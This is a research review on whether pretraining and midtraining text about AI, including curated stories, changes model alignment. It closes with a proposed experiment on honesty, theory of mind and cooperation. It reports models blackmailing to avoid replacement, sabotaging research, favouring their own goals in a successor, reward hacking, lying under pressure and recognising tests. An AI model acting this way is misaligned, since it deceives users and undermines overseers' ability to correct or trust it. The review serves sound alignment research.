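Kutasov and colleagues changed the AI's name in a similar test, in which the AI could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved fairly often when the AI was called Claude, and much more often when it had another name. This suggests that post-training had improved the character called Claude more than the model's general idea of an AI. The result doesn't show where that general idea came from. A model could learn about AIs that resist shutdown from safety researchers' essays, and about blackmail from thrillers with no AI in them.

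Training on stories about good AI also reduced the misconduct, but that doesn't show what caused it, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. Removing text about AI from the training data and seeing what changes would be more informative.

### Removing and adding text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they filtered out about 9% of the pretraining data, removing text about AI in general and negative text about intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000.

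Two other models trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. The documents showed AIs behaving well for one model and badly for the other. They took the form of news articles, research papers, lectures, science fiction passages and film plot summaries. Each described a high-stakes choice an AI faced, what the AI did, and why it rejected the alternative.

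The researchers then asked the models 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of these questions. The other 1,503 came from a different source and had no matching documents.

The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. The last column shows the rates after post-training, with the models instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

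| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without | Questions with matching documents, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The drop from 45% to 31% is good evidence that training text about AI affects how a model predicts an AI will behave. But the filter removed news and research as well as fiction, so the result can't show that science fiction is the cause.

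The documents about badly behaved AI had a smaller effect, and after post-training, the model trained on them did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. But when they added such documents only during midtraining, the model still chose the misaligned option 42% of the time after post-training. The effect of bad examples seems to depend on when they appear in training, which makes it harder to attribute an assistant's behaviour to old films and novels.

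The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect. The model also improved on questions without matching documents, so it hadn't just memorised thousands of answers. But those questions had the same format and similar themes, so it could have learned a general rule, such as choosing the option in which the AI accepts human control. An ordinary OLMo 2 model of about the same size, given the same questions and instruction, chose the misaligned option 8% of the time, so the final score isn't exceptional.

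### Why long stories did worse

Some of these documents were short pieces of science fiction. Tice and colleagues also tested two collections of longer stories, adding each during midtraining:

- The first had 5,219 works of public-domain fiction, rewritten to include a kindly AI, with 881 million tokens in total. In one, Huckleberry Finn has a happy and steadfast AI companion.
- The second had 28,872 new stories, with 346 million tokens in total. They featured a virtuous character who followed a list of principles and had a made-up symbol in place of a name.

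Both collections did much worse than the targeted documents at reducing misaligned choices. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make an assistant trustworthy by training it on stories selected or written to shape what it learns.

Tice and colleagues offer several explanations. The targeted documents described the kinds of choices in the questions, whereas the stories covered a much wider range of situations. Many of the stories' tokens also described scenery, plot and other characters, and the AI often wasn't the main character. A model of this size may also be unable to apply the example of a loyal friend in a low-stakes story to a decision about its own successor.

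The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the stories differed from the documents in length, subject and style. A character's resemblance to the assistant may also matter. In *Story Imprinting*, characters who resembled the assistant influenced it most, and Huck's companion may not seem much like a chatbot.

When the researchers told the model that it was the character from the second collection, it made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary web text. However, they had also filtered text about AI out of its training data, which by itself reduces misaligned choices, so the stories may explain only part of the difference.

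### Stories that show what an AI is thinking

Kutasov and colleagues had more success with fiction. They gave Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave, to a model that had only been pretrained. The model then wrote stories about a superintelligent AI that lives by those principles.

They then trained a Claude base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, and then on a general set of conversations. This model behaved significantly better on tests of blackmail and similar misconduct than a model trained only on the conversations. The stories weren't about blackmail and weren't designed to resemble the tests.

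A second collection of about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) narrated the AI's inner life. The character sets healthy boundaries, copes with self-criticism, and stays calm in difficult conversations. Many of the stories are about ordinary but challenging exchanges with users. The researchers reasoned that a model's representation of a character draws heavily on human psychology, so a character with good mental health might respond to new situations as a healthy person would.

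Adding these stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. In the best result, a large set of documents about the constitution, combined with stories, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know what makes the stories work. They believe that the focus on psychological health matters, but that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might be enough. Their comparison can't show which is right, because the model that read about the AI's inner life also read 30 million more tokens about an AI behaving well, and they had already found that blackmail kept falling as they added more constitution documents. Peskin and Astington's experiment with four-year-olds had the control missing here, because both groups heard the same books, one with the characters' thoughts and one without.

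These stories were also much shorter than the ones Tice and colleagues used. They averaged about 2,500 tokens, compared with about 12,000 in one of the earlier collections and 169,000 in the other. This fits the idea that long plots dilute the lesson, but the two teams also used different models and tests.

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. This is weak evidence that training on stories improves behavior, because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations unlike its training scenarios it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5.

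### Reasons and conduct

A story can show what a character does, why they do it, or both. Kutasov and colleagues' best evidence on whether the actions or the reasons matter more comes from transcripts rather than stories.

Researchers collected about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant could reach its goal unethically but doesn't. Fine-tuning on these transcripts reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%, even though the situations closely resembled those in the test.

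The researchers then generated new responses while instructing the assistant to think carefully about the role of AI, and removed this instruction before training. The assistant still did the right thing, but it was more likely to discuss its values and explain its choice. Training on these responses reduced misconduct to about 3%. The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with sets of equal size and found a similar pattern.

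This is strong evidence that models learn poorly from examples of good conduct alone. It is weaker evidence that adding reasons fixes the problem, because the instruction also told the assistant to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The responses may therefore have differed in attitude as well as explanation.

In the most efficient training set, the user rather than the assistant faced a dilemma and asked for advice. In one example, someone who protects a power grid from hackers asks whether to let automated defences act without human approval. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, and reduced misconduct to about 1%. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit the constitution better. Without this step, the rate was 19%.

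*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of giving reasons more directly. A model spec is a document that describes how a model should behave, much like Claude's constitution. The researchers trained two copies of a Llama model on synthetic documents that explained a set of cheese preferences. One copy's documents gave the reason that the cheeses were affordable, and the other's gave the reason that they were American. Both copies then learned from the same conversations, in which an assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie.

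Afterwards, the first copy preferred affordable options in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions. Training on the same conduct had produced different values, depending on the reasons given in the documents each copy was trained on beforehand.

The method also worked on agentic tests, in which a model acts on its own with tools. In these tests, the model worked as a company's email agent and could do harm to avoid being replaced. Training on documents about a spec, then on conversations that put it into practice, reduced misconduct from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither the documents alone nor the conversations alone reduced it nearly as much.

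Li and colleagues also compared a spec of five bare rules with two longer versions, one that explained the values behind each rule and one that added more detailed rules. Both additions reduced misconduct. Explanations were better at stopping the models from misinterpreting their rules to justify harm. One model did this in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with detailed rules and 2% with explanations.

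This recalls the findings on mothers' explanatory talk, though those concern children's understanding rather than their behaviour.

### What later training can undo

A developer needs the effect of such documents to last through the rest of training. OpenAI tested this in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), using a model similar to its o4-mini. One version was trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither set.

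OpenAI then trained all three to reason, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. It left out safety training, which could have obscured the effect of the documents.

The versions ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. But on seven tests based on conversations, the two versions trained on documents about AI scored at least as well as the third version, and about the same as each other on five of the tests. The good documents led to better behaviour on a blackmail test, while the bad documents led to better behaviour on a test of concern for human wellbeing. On agentic tests, which included impossible coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, the three versions did not differ significantly on average.

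If documents about bad AI help as much as documents about good AI, the model can't simply be imitating the characters. OpenAI suggests that both kinds may teach the model more about how an AI can go wrong, which might help it learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning. The documents could also make a model better at detecting when it is being tested.

A researcher behind the original documents replied that most of the effect did seem to come from making these ideas more familiar, rather than from selecting a character with good traits. But the researcher saw signs of progress on a few agentic tests that the documents had targeted more clearly, and added that the team had created the documents in about three days to answer a narrow question and that better ones could do much more. Geodesic Research, which led the original study, has since written that the method is "not a one-size-fits-all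 solution" when a developer's full post-training follows it.

Two studies from September 2026 also found that the effects can be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about AIs that follow a charter for sharing out the work, with rules such as favouring the crew that has had the fewest voyages. They then trained the model on 8,192 examples in which the right crew under the charter was also the cheapest.

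When the charter and the price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour the cheapest crew over the charter. This model followed the charter only 13% of the time, yet it still endorsed the charter in conversation about as readily as before. The preschoolers in Romania showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did.

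The model also applied the charter poorly to cases that the practice examples left out. In another experiment, every example followed the charter, but two of its seven clauses never came up. The model obeyed those two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the charter documents. The benefit shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' demonstrations of the two clauses with general descriptions. This suggests that a story would teach more by showing a character facing a specific choice than by praising the character's honesty.

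*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) studies reward hacking, or getting a reward without doing the task, for example by making a program quit before its tests run. Models that learn to do this can become misaligned in other ways. To prevent this broader misalignment, Jose and Stastny trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 200 million tokens of documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to find flaws in training.

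The model adopted this view and defended it in debate. But once it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models that had never read the documents. Telling the model during reinforcement learning that hacking was acceptable prevented the wider misalignment.

In a control experiment, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views did lead the model to adopt those views when it learned to hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association more easily than override an old one. If so, it may be harder to replace what a model has learned from stories about evil AI than to teach it something new.

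### Raising a model like a child

One way to avoid the old associations is to teach values from the beginning. Aydin and colleagues call this "model raising" and compare it to bringing up a child, whose knowledge and values develop together. In their view, developers currently teach a model knowledge first and add values afterwards.

One proposal is to rewrite the training text as the experience of a single "I". For example, the model would read a line such as "I am reading *Moby-Dick* today" before the text of the novel. Lessons would come from people, such as a kind grandfather who teaches care for the land while explaining forestry. The material would progress from simple definitions of honesty to hard ethical dilemmas, as a child's education does.

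Aydin and colleagues acknowledge the danger of treating a model too much like a person, but argue that humans are the only example we have of aligning a general intelligence. That is a reason to look to child-rearing for ideas, though it doesn't show that those ideas will work on a network that predicts text.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), several of whom helped make the proposal, tested part of it in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They inserted short first-person reflections into about 10% of the documents in 500 billion tokens of ordinary text. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and commented on the preceding text using principles from a constitution. Half of the selected text was harmful and half was harmless.

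The reflections are more like a reader's thoughts about a book than a new book. They add something like the discussion that accompanies a story, which ordinary pretraining leaves out, although they comment on values rather than explain what characters believe.

The reflections appeared throughout pretraining for one model with 3 billion parameters, and only during midtraining for another. Both models were then trained on conversations written in the same style, so that the assistant would take on the character who had made the reflections.

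The model that had reflections from the start followed the constitution more closely than the late-trained model and made better choices in moral dilemmas that its training had not targeted. It chose the risky option in these dilemmas less often, by about 19 percentage points. The gap was only about 4 points with a smaller model and a fifth as much text. Late reflections worked at least as well as early ones for resisting users who try to trick a model into helping with harmful requests.

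Two further results limit what this shows about stories. In the smaller model, third-person reflections did little to improve how well it followed the constitution. This suggests that ordinary third-person stories about an admirable character may not help much either, though the researchers didn't test stories. The benefit in moral dilemmas also appeared only when the conversations used in post-training matched the reflections.

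Fine-tuning on unrelated educational material weakened the values of all the models, but those with early reflections kept their lead. Mixing in some of the earlier safety examples, one for every 20 new ones, restored most of what the models had lost.

The study didn't test the rest of the child-rearing analogy. It kept the documents in their usual order instead of arranging them from simple to difficult, and the model had no conversations with a grandfather. The results therefore support including first-person commentary on values early in training, but not the claim that a model needs to go through stages like those of a childhood.

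### Why the results disagree

The four programmes asked similar questions under very different conditions.

| Programme | Models | Text added | Tests | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Short documents about AI in high-stakes situations, and long stories | Two-option questions, most with matching documents | Example conversations and preferences, including safety |
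| OpenAI | Similar to o4-mini | Some of the same short documents | The same questions, then conversations and agentic tests | Reasoning training without safety training |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Versions of Claude, mainly Sonnet and Haiku | Documents about the constitution, and short stories | Agentic tests unlike the added text | General conversations, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness in some experiments |
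| Minder and colleagues | 1.7 and 3 billion parameters | First-person reflections | Questions on the constitution, and unfamiliar moral dilemmas | Conversations matched to the reflections |

Tice and colleagues' results and OpenAI's are compatible. Both found an effect on questions that resembled the training documents, and OpenAI found that the effect weakened as the tests became less similar to them.

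The conflict between OpenAI's and Anthropic's results is harder to explain, because Kutasov and colleagues' tests were also unlike the training text. The main reason may be a difference in later training. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements survived reinforcement learning, but the tasks were designed to make the model harmless, so they encouraged the same behaviour as the documents. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded success at other tasks. This explanation is plausible because Baines and colleagues found that a few conflicting examples reversed the model's behaviour.

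Another difference is that many of Anthropic's documents discussed Claude by name and in detail, whereas OpenAI used scenarios about various AIs. A model may learn more about how to behave from a text that is clearly about the character it will play.

Model size explains less. The effect was strong in some small models and weak in OpenAI's larger one, and Minder and colleagues' early reflections helped more as the model and its training data grew together. The role of timing is also unclear. Tice and colleagues found that, measured after post-training, adding documents at the very end of training worked almost as well (15% misaligned choices) as including them throughout (13%), and better than adding them during midtraining (24%). Their late documents closely matched the questions, whereas Minder and colleagues needed values to carry over to unfamiliar dilemmas, which may take longer to learn.

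Nobody has yet trained one copy of a model on OpenAI's texts and another on Anthropic's, then given both copies the same post-training. Until someone does, it will be hard to tell whether Anthropic's stories were better or their task was just easier.

### Honesty, compassion and AI misconduct

Much of this research measures how an AI responds to threats and temptations that people rarely face, such as a plan to replace it or a chance to design its successor. A model could learn to accept being shut down but still mislead a customer about a refund.

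Tice and colleagues' questions include deception and flattery, but the headline figures combine these with power-seeking and other subjects. Training on their documents also had little effect on broad personality traits such as agreeableness, which the researchers take as a sign that the effect was fairly narrow. Kutasov and colleagues' main tests cover blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. All three wrong people, and framing someone requires dishonesty, but in these tests the AI acts on its own in an extreme situation.

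The most realistic evidence on everyday honesty comes from OpenAI, which ran one test on real ChatGPT conversations that tended to draw out deceptive replies. Models trained on documents about good AI scored similarly to models trained on documents about bad AI, so this test provides no evidence that the assistant learned honesty from well-behaved characters.

Minder and colleagues' results are more encouraging. In one of their dilemmas, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and can either report them or hide them so that patients can keep taking the drug. Across such dilemmas, the choices of the model with early reflections favoured truthfulness and justice most, whereas those of the other models favoured learning and creativity. But the researchers measured the probability of each written option, which is closer to asking children what they should do than to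 watching whether they confess.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested compassion more directly in *Alignment midtraining for animals*. They trained a Llama model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that associated helpful AI with concern for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning about animals, while a model trained on questions and answers with similar content scored 40%. Some of the compassion extended to humans. The documents contained far more text than the answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the document format. The advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples.

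There is less evidence on cooperation. The charter that Baines and colleagues used divides work fairly, but the model had nothing to gain by breaking it. None of the four programmes' main tests had a model decide whether to cooperate with a partner it could exploit, as the game with the shared pool of tokens does.

The programmes weren't designed to improve theory of mind either. To blackmail Kyle, Claude already had to understand that he wanted to keep his affair secret and would fear exposure. After training on stories and documents about well-behaved AIs, it blackmailed him less often, but there is no sign that it understood him any better.

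## How to test whether curated stories teach honest and cooperative reasoning

Anthropic's most successful stories combined a plot, an admirable character and an account of that character's thoughts, so nobody can tell which of these made them successful. To find out, researchers would have to vary each one separately and then measure theory of mind, honesty and cooperation in the same models, which none of the existing studies did.

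### Six sets of training text

The experiment would start with one body of ordinary web text and exchange a small share of it for something else. Four of the replacements differ in two ways: whether the text is a story or plain exposition, and whether it spells out people's beliefs and their reasons for being honest. Short samples might look like this:

| | Beliefs and reasons spelled out | Beliefs and reasons removed |
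|---|---|---|
| Story | Ruth put the chocolate in the piano and went out. Daniel moved it to the oven. Ruth came back and looked in the piano, because she thought the chocolate was still there. Daniel didn't want to mislead her, so he told her where it was. | Ruth put the chocolate in the piano and went out. Daniel moved it to the oven. Ruth came back, and Daniel told her where it was. She opened the oven and broke off a piece for each of them. |
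| Exposition | People who leave a room don't see what happens there, so they look for things where they last saw them. If you move someone's chocolate, tell them where it is, because otherwise you will mislead them. | People keep chocolate in all sorts of places, including pianos and ovens. If you move someone's chocolate, tell them where it is. Chocolate melts easily, so make sure the oven is off. |

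All four samples show or recommend the same honest act, so if spelling out beliefs and reasons makes a model more honest, it can't be because the model saw more examples of honesty.

In the story on the right, Ruth still has to not know something at first, or Daniel would have nothing to tell her. But he tells her before she looks, so a model never has to use her mistaken belief to predict the next word.

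A fifth group of models would get ordinary novels, and a sixth would keep the original web text. Researchers call such groups arms. Each comparison between them isolates something different:

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Both story arms against both exposition arms | Narrative form matters |
| Both arms with beliefs and reasons against both without | Spelling out beliefs and reasons matters |
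| The gain from spelling them out in stories against the same gain in exposition | Beliefs and reasons teach more (or less) inside a story |
| Novels against untouched web text | Extra fiction of the ordinary kind matters |
| Stories with beliefs and reasons against novels | Stories written for the purpose work better (or worse) than ordinary fiction |

The untouched arm still contains stories, because web text includes many personal blogs. The experiment would therefore measure the effect of adding more stories, rather than the effect of having any.

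The design also tests beliefs and honest reasons together, so if models became more honest, a second experiment would have to separate the two. It would also be useful to add a story in which Ruth walks to the piano and the text doesn't say why. Peskin and Astington's four-year-olds seemed to gain at least as much from books that left the characters' thoughts unstated, and if the practice account is right, a model should too.

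### Keeping the texts alike

The simplest way to match the four synthetic texts is to write them as a set from one outline. *Story Imprinting* similarly based its harmful and harmless stories on the same 140 everyday scenarios and kept them the same length. Its spreadsheet experiment changed the narration but kept each dialogue fixed. The same language model should write all four versions so that style doesn't differ between arms.

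Each arm of the experiment needs the same number of tokens and a similar number of distinct texts. Otherwise one model could train on the same texts more times than another, as the Norwegian fiction model did.

Researchers can match the vocabulary of the curated and control stories, except for words such as "thought" and "because," which are part of what the experiment varies. In the control stories, they can replace those words with equally common ones. About half the stated beliefs should be true. Otherwise a model could learn that characters who "think" something are usually wrong, as OLMo 2 apparently did.

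Sentence length and word frequency are easy to equalise across the four texts. A better check that their reading levels match is to run the texts through an existing language model and compare its average penalty on each, which shows how predictable each text is.

**Topic.** An automatic classifier can confirm that every arm has the same mixture of kitchens, offices and hospitals.

Some differences between the stories and the exposition will remain, because adding names and a sequence of events to exposition would turn it into a story. Novels differ from the synthetic texts in almost every respect, so the novel arm works better as a benchmark than as a controlled comparison.

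### How large a difference the experiment could detect

In an illustrative version of the experiment, each model has 1 billion parameters and trains on 100 billion tokens, of which 5% (5 billion) differ between arms. Each of the six arms has five models, for a total of 30.

The five models in an arm differ only in their random seed, a number that sets the network's random starting values and the order of the training text. Models with different seeds get slightly different scores even when trained on the same text, so with only one model per arm, researchers can't tell whether a difference comes from the stories or the seed. Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition, and their error bars show variation across eight versions of the prompt rather than across training runs.

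Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The difference between two averages of five models then has a standard error of

1.5 × √(2/5) ≈ 0.95 points

With ten models, a difference has to exceed 2.31 standard errors to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. For an 80% chance of clearing that threshold (80% power), the true difference has to be about 0.89 standard errors larger still:

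(2.31 + 0.89) × 0.95 ≈ 3.0 points

Comparing both story arms with both exposition arms puts ten models on each side, which lowers the smallest detectable difference to about 2 points. The most interesting question is whether spelling out beliefs helps more in stories than in exposition. That effect is the hardest to detect because researchers have to subtract one difference from another, which combines the noise of all four arms, so it would have to reach about 4 points.

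All of these figures scale with the assumed 1.5 points. The table replaces that assumption with measured values that *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports for ten models with 7 billion parameters.

| Source of the standard deviation | Standard deviation | Two arms | Stories against exposition | Difference between differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
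| Social IQa (1,954 questions) | 0.55 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Assumption in the example | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| COPA, a test of cause and effect (100 questions) | 2.15 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 5.7 |

An estimate of 1.5 points looks cautious for a test with one or two thousand questions but is too low for a test with a hundred. However, Madaan and colleagues trained all their models on the same text in the same order, and changing the order too would probably add some variation.

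In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared ten seeds at each of five smaller model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and found training largely stable. But two of the ten largest models had sudden jumps in the training penalty and drops in accuracy. If an arm of five models included one like this, and it scored 10 points too low, the arm's average would fall by 2 points. Researchers should therefore decide beforehand to replace any model whose training penalty jumps, and do so before they see its test scores.

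The largest model in *PolyPythias* is less than half the size of the one in the example. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), three runs of a 1.6-billion-parameter model scored between 53.2% and 54.2% on Social IQa, but they differed only in the last tenth of their training text. By contrast, *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds in 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, which is almost exactly the set-up here. It therefore makes sense to train the five untouched models first and measure how much their scores vary before choosing the number of seeds.

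Researchers can also reduce the noise:

- They can average each model's scores over its last few checkpoints, the copies saved during training. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that this made comparisons more reliable. Over the last 30 checkpoints of one 1-billion-parameter run, accuracy on a science test had ranged over 1.7 points.
- They can record the probability of the right answer instead of counting right answers. On Social IQa, this roughly quadrupled the ratio of signal to noise in Madaan and colleagues' models.
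- They can use the same five seeds in every arm and compare models in pairs. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the average score of the baseline varied by 0.5 points across three seeds, while the gain over the baseline varied by only 0.2.

If paired models' scores correlated at 0.8, five pairs would be enough to detect a difference of about 1.6 points, compared with 3 without pairing. If their scores were unrelated, the smallest detectable difference would rise slightly with pairing, to about 3.5 points.

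### The size of the models

Training the 30 models would take fairly little compute. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours on H100 processors to train each of their models. If compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, one model in the example would take about 530 hours, and all 30 together would take less than one of theirs. Generating the 20 billion tokens of synthetic text for the four arms would be a larger job, though Tice and colleagues generated about 11 billion.

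The 1-billion-parameter model would probably fail the theory of mind tests whatever it read, as the smallest models in Rivière and colleagues' study did, so a null result from it would mean very little. It is still useful for measuring noise and finding mistakes in the texts.

A more informative version would take an existing model with at least 7 billion parameters and replace 5% of the data in a 100-billion-token midtraining stage with curated stories. By the same arithmetic, 30 such runs would take about 110,000 processor hours. However, the model would already have been trained on many stories, and probably on several accounts of the Sally-Anne task. The experiment could therefore show whether curated stories improve a model's theory of mind or change its social disposition, but not whether it originally acquired theory of mind from fiction.

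### Measuring theory of mind

Researchers should fix the training text first, then have people who haven't read it write the test stories. Each false-belief story needs a matching true-belief version and questions about plain facts. Some tests should also require the model to act on what someone knows, since a model can state a person's belief correctly and still fail to use it. The main measure would be a held-out evaluation that uses situations such as a misdirected email or a changed password instead of hidden objects.

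Because the researchers would control all the later training, they wouldn't face the "training away" that Hu and colleagues describe in commercial models.

### Measuring honesty under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty by comparing a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers without that pressure. A truthfulness test that only checked facts would reward a model for greater knowledge.

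The test has 1,500 examples, with 500 held back to check whether models have overfitted to the public ones. Each example concerns a checkable statement, such as "The US poverty rate was above 5% in 2020." The model gets a prompt that gives it a reason to state a falsehood. Separately, it answers neutral questions about the same fact three times, plus two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. Another language model then identifies the answer given in each reply. If the tested model's neutral answers agree with each other but contradict its reply under pressure, that reply counts as a lie. The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie.

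*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six forms of pressure to lie, including requests to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and defend a falsehood the model has already told.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the well-known ones they list, lying rates ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest. This makes the test better suited to this experiment, because stories that only made a model more capable would be unlikely to raise its honesty score.

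Scores also vary widely in newer results. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3% while the other models scored around 45%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports raising Llama 3.3 70B from 53.6% to between 75% and 81% by adjusting its internal states as it answered. The gains were smaller for invented statistics than for known facts, so researchers should report each kind of pressure separately.

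A high score can still mislead, because evading the question or having no consistent belief doesn't count as lying. Suppose a model lies in 40% of cases, tells the truth in 40% and evades in 20%, for a score of 60%. If stories led it to evade half the questions it used to lie about, its score would rise to 80% without it telling the truth any more often. Small models could also score well because they don't know enough to lie. Reporting truths, lies, evasions and missing beliefs separately would fix this.

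Answers that break the required format can also bias the comparison. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), fine-tuning made it hard for a Qwen model to answer in the format a deception benchmark required. If one arm broke the format more often than the others and researchers dropped the unusable answers, they would be comparing the arms on different sets of questions.

The most serious problem for a study of stories is that a model may treat the test prompt as fiction. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a MASK prompt in which the model is a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured him that everything was secure, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice. Those details suggest it was playing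 a character, and an actor who says something false on stage isn't lying to the audience. A model trained on extra stories might start role-playing more readily, and would then look less honest than a model trained on exposition.

Later collections of lies don't solve this. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes Liar's Bench, which contains honest and deceptive replies in six kinds of situation, but is meant to test lie detectors rather than measure how often a model lies. Smith and colleagues tried an early version of one of its tests, in which a user says that a correct answer will help them build a weapon. One model gave a wrong answer, then immediately explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, so it probably wasn't trying to deceive the user.

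A useful supplementary test would copy the game in which children peeked at a toy. The model would do a real task with tools, such as checking 50 invoices, one of which won't open, and then report to someone who hopes to hear that everything is finished. The computer's log would show what the model did, so researchers wouldn't have to infer its beliefs from other conversations. The task also wouldn't prompt the model to play a character.

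### Measuring cooperation

Tests of cooperation need a conflict between what is good for one player and what is good for the group. In a commons game, players face this conflict when they decide how much to take from a shared resource. One version in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) has ten players and a pool of 100 units, from which each player can take up to ten. The program triples what is left and divides it equally among the players. Each extra unit a player takes therefore raises that player's total by 0.7 units and lowers the combined total of the other nine by 2.7. Each player ends up with 30 units if nobody takes anything, but only 10 if everyone takes ten.

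Other versions last many rounds and let the resource grow back. In one from *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), a single round in which everyone is greedy destroys the resource permanently. In GovSim, a 2024 test that *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) summarises, most groups of models failed to preserve the resource.

But a model may also cooperate out of habit. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had groups of six play a ten-round game. Each player starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 per round. If the group contributes less than 120 in total, a catastrophe may destroy everything the players have kept. The researchers varied the probability of catastrophe and included a condition where it was zero, so contributing helped nobody.

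They also placed single models among five scripted partners. The group can't reach 120 if the partners never contribute, and it reaches 120 without the model if they always contribute the maximum. Either way, the model's contributions are wasted, though the partners' pattern may take a few rounds to become clear. The table shows the average contribution out of 40 units.

| Model | No risk of catastrophe | No risk, and told that only its own payoff matters | Partners never contribute | Partners always contribute the maximum |
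|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 29.9 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 30.7 | 32.9 |

Four of the five models contributed when there was nothing to protect. Qwen3 gave more to partners who gave nothing than to generous ones, and it contributed 12 units after the target was out of reach. Grok 4.20 reached the target every time it played with copies of itself and would look like the ideal partner in that game, but it kept contributing long after the group was safe.

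A model that learned from curated stories to cooperate unconditionally would score well on a simple measure of cooperation. Researchers should therefore test models against scripted partners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The partners could include one who always cooperates, one who always defects, one who copies the model's last move, and one who cooperates for half the game and then exploits the model.

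A selfish model would also cooperate with the copier until the last round, because it benefits from doing so. The partner who always cooperates is a better test of disposition, because the model could exploit that partner without penalty. A sensible, cooperative model would treat this partner well and stop cooperating with the two exploiters.

Averages over a group can hide these differences, so *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compares models with people on how much groups cooperate and how individuals respond to one another. Mixed groups are also worth testing. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target in Huynh and colleagues' game, but when one Qwen3 replaced a copy, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen3 usually stopped contributing in the last round.

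### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Smith and colleagues asked Gemini models whether various prompts looked like prompts from real use. The larger, newer models rated most kinds of MASK prompt as much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked to guess the job of each prompt's writer, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer for the MASK prompts, but seldom for the real ones. The researchers caution that asking a model about realism may itself make it suspicious.

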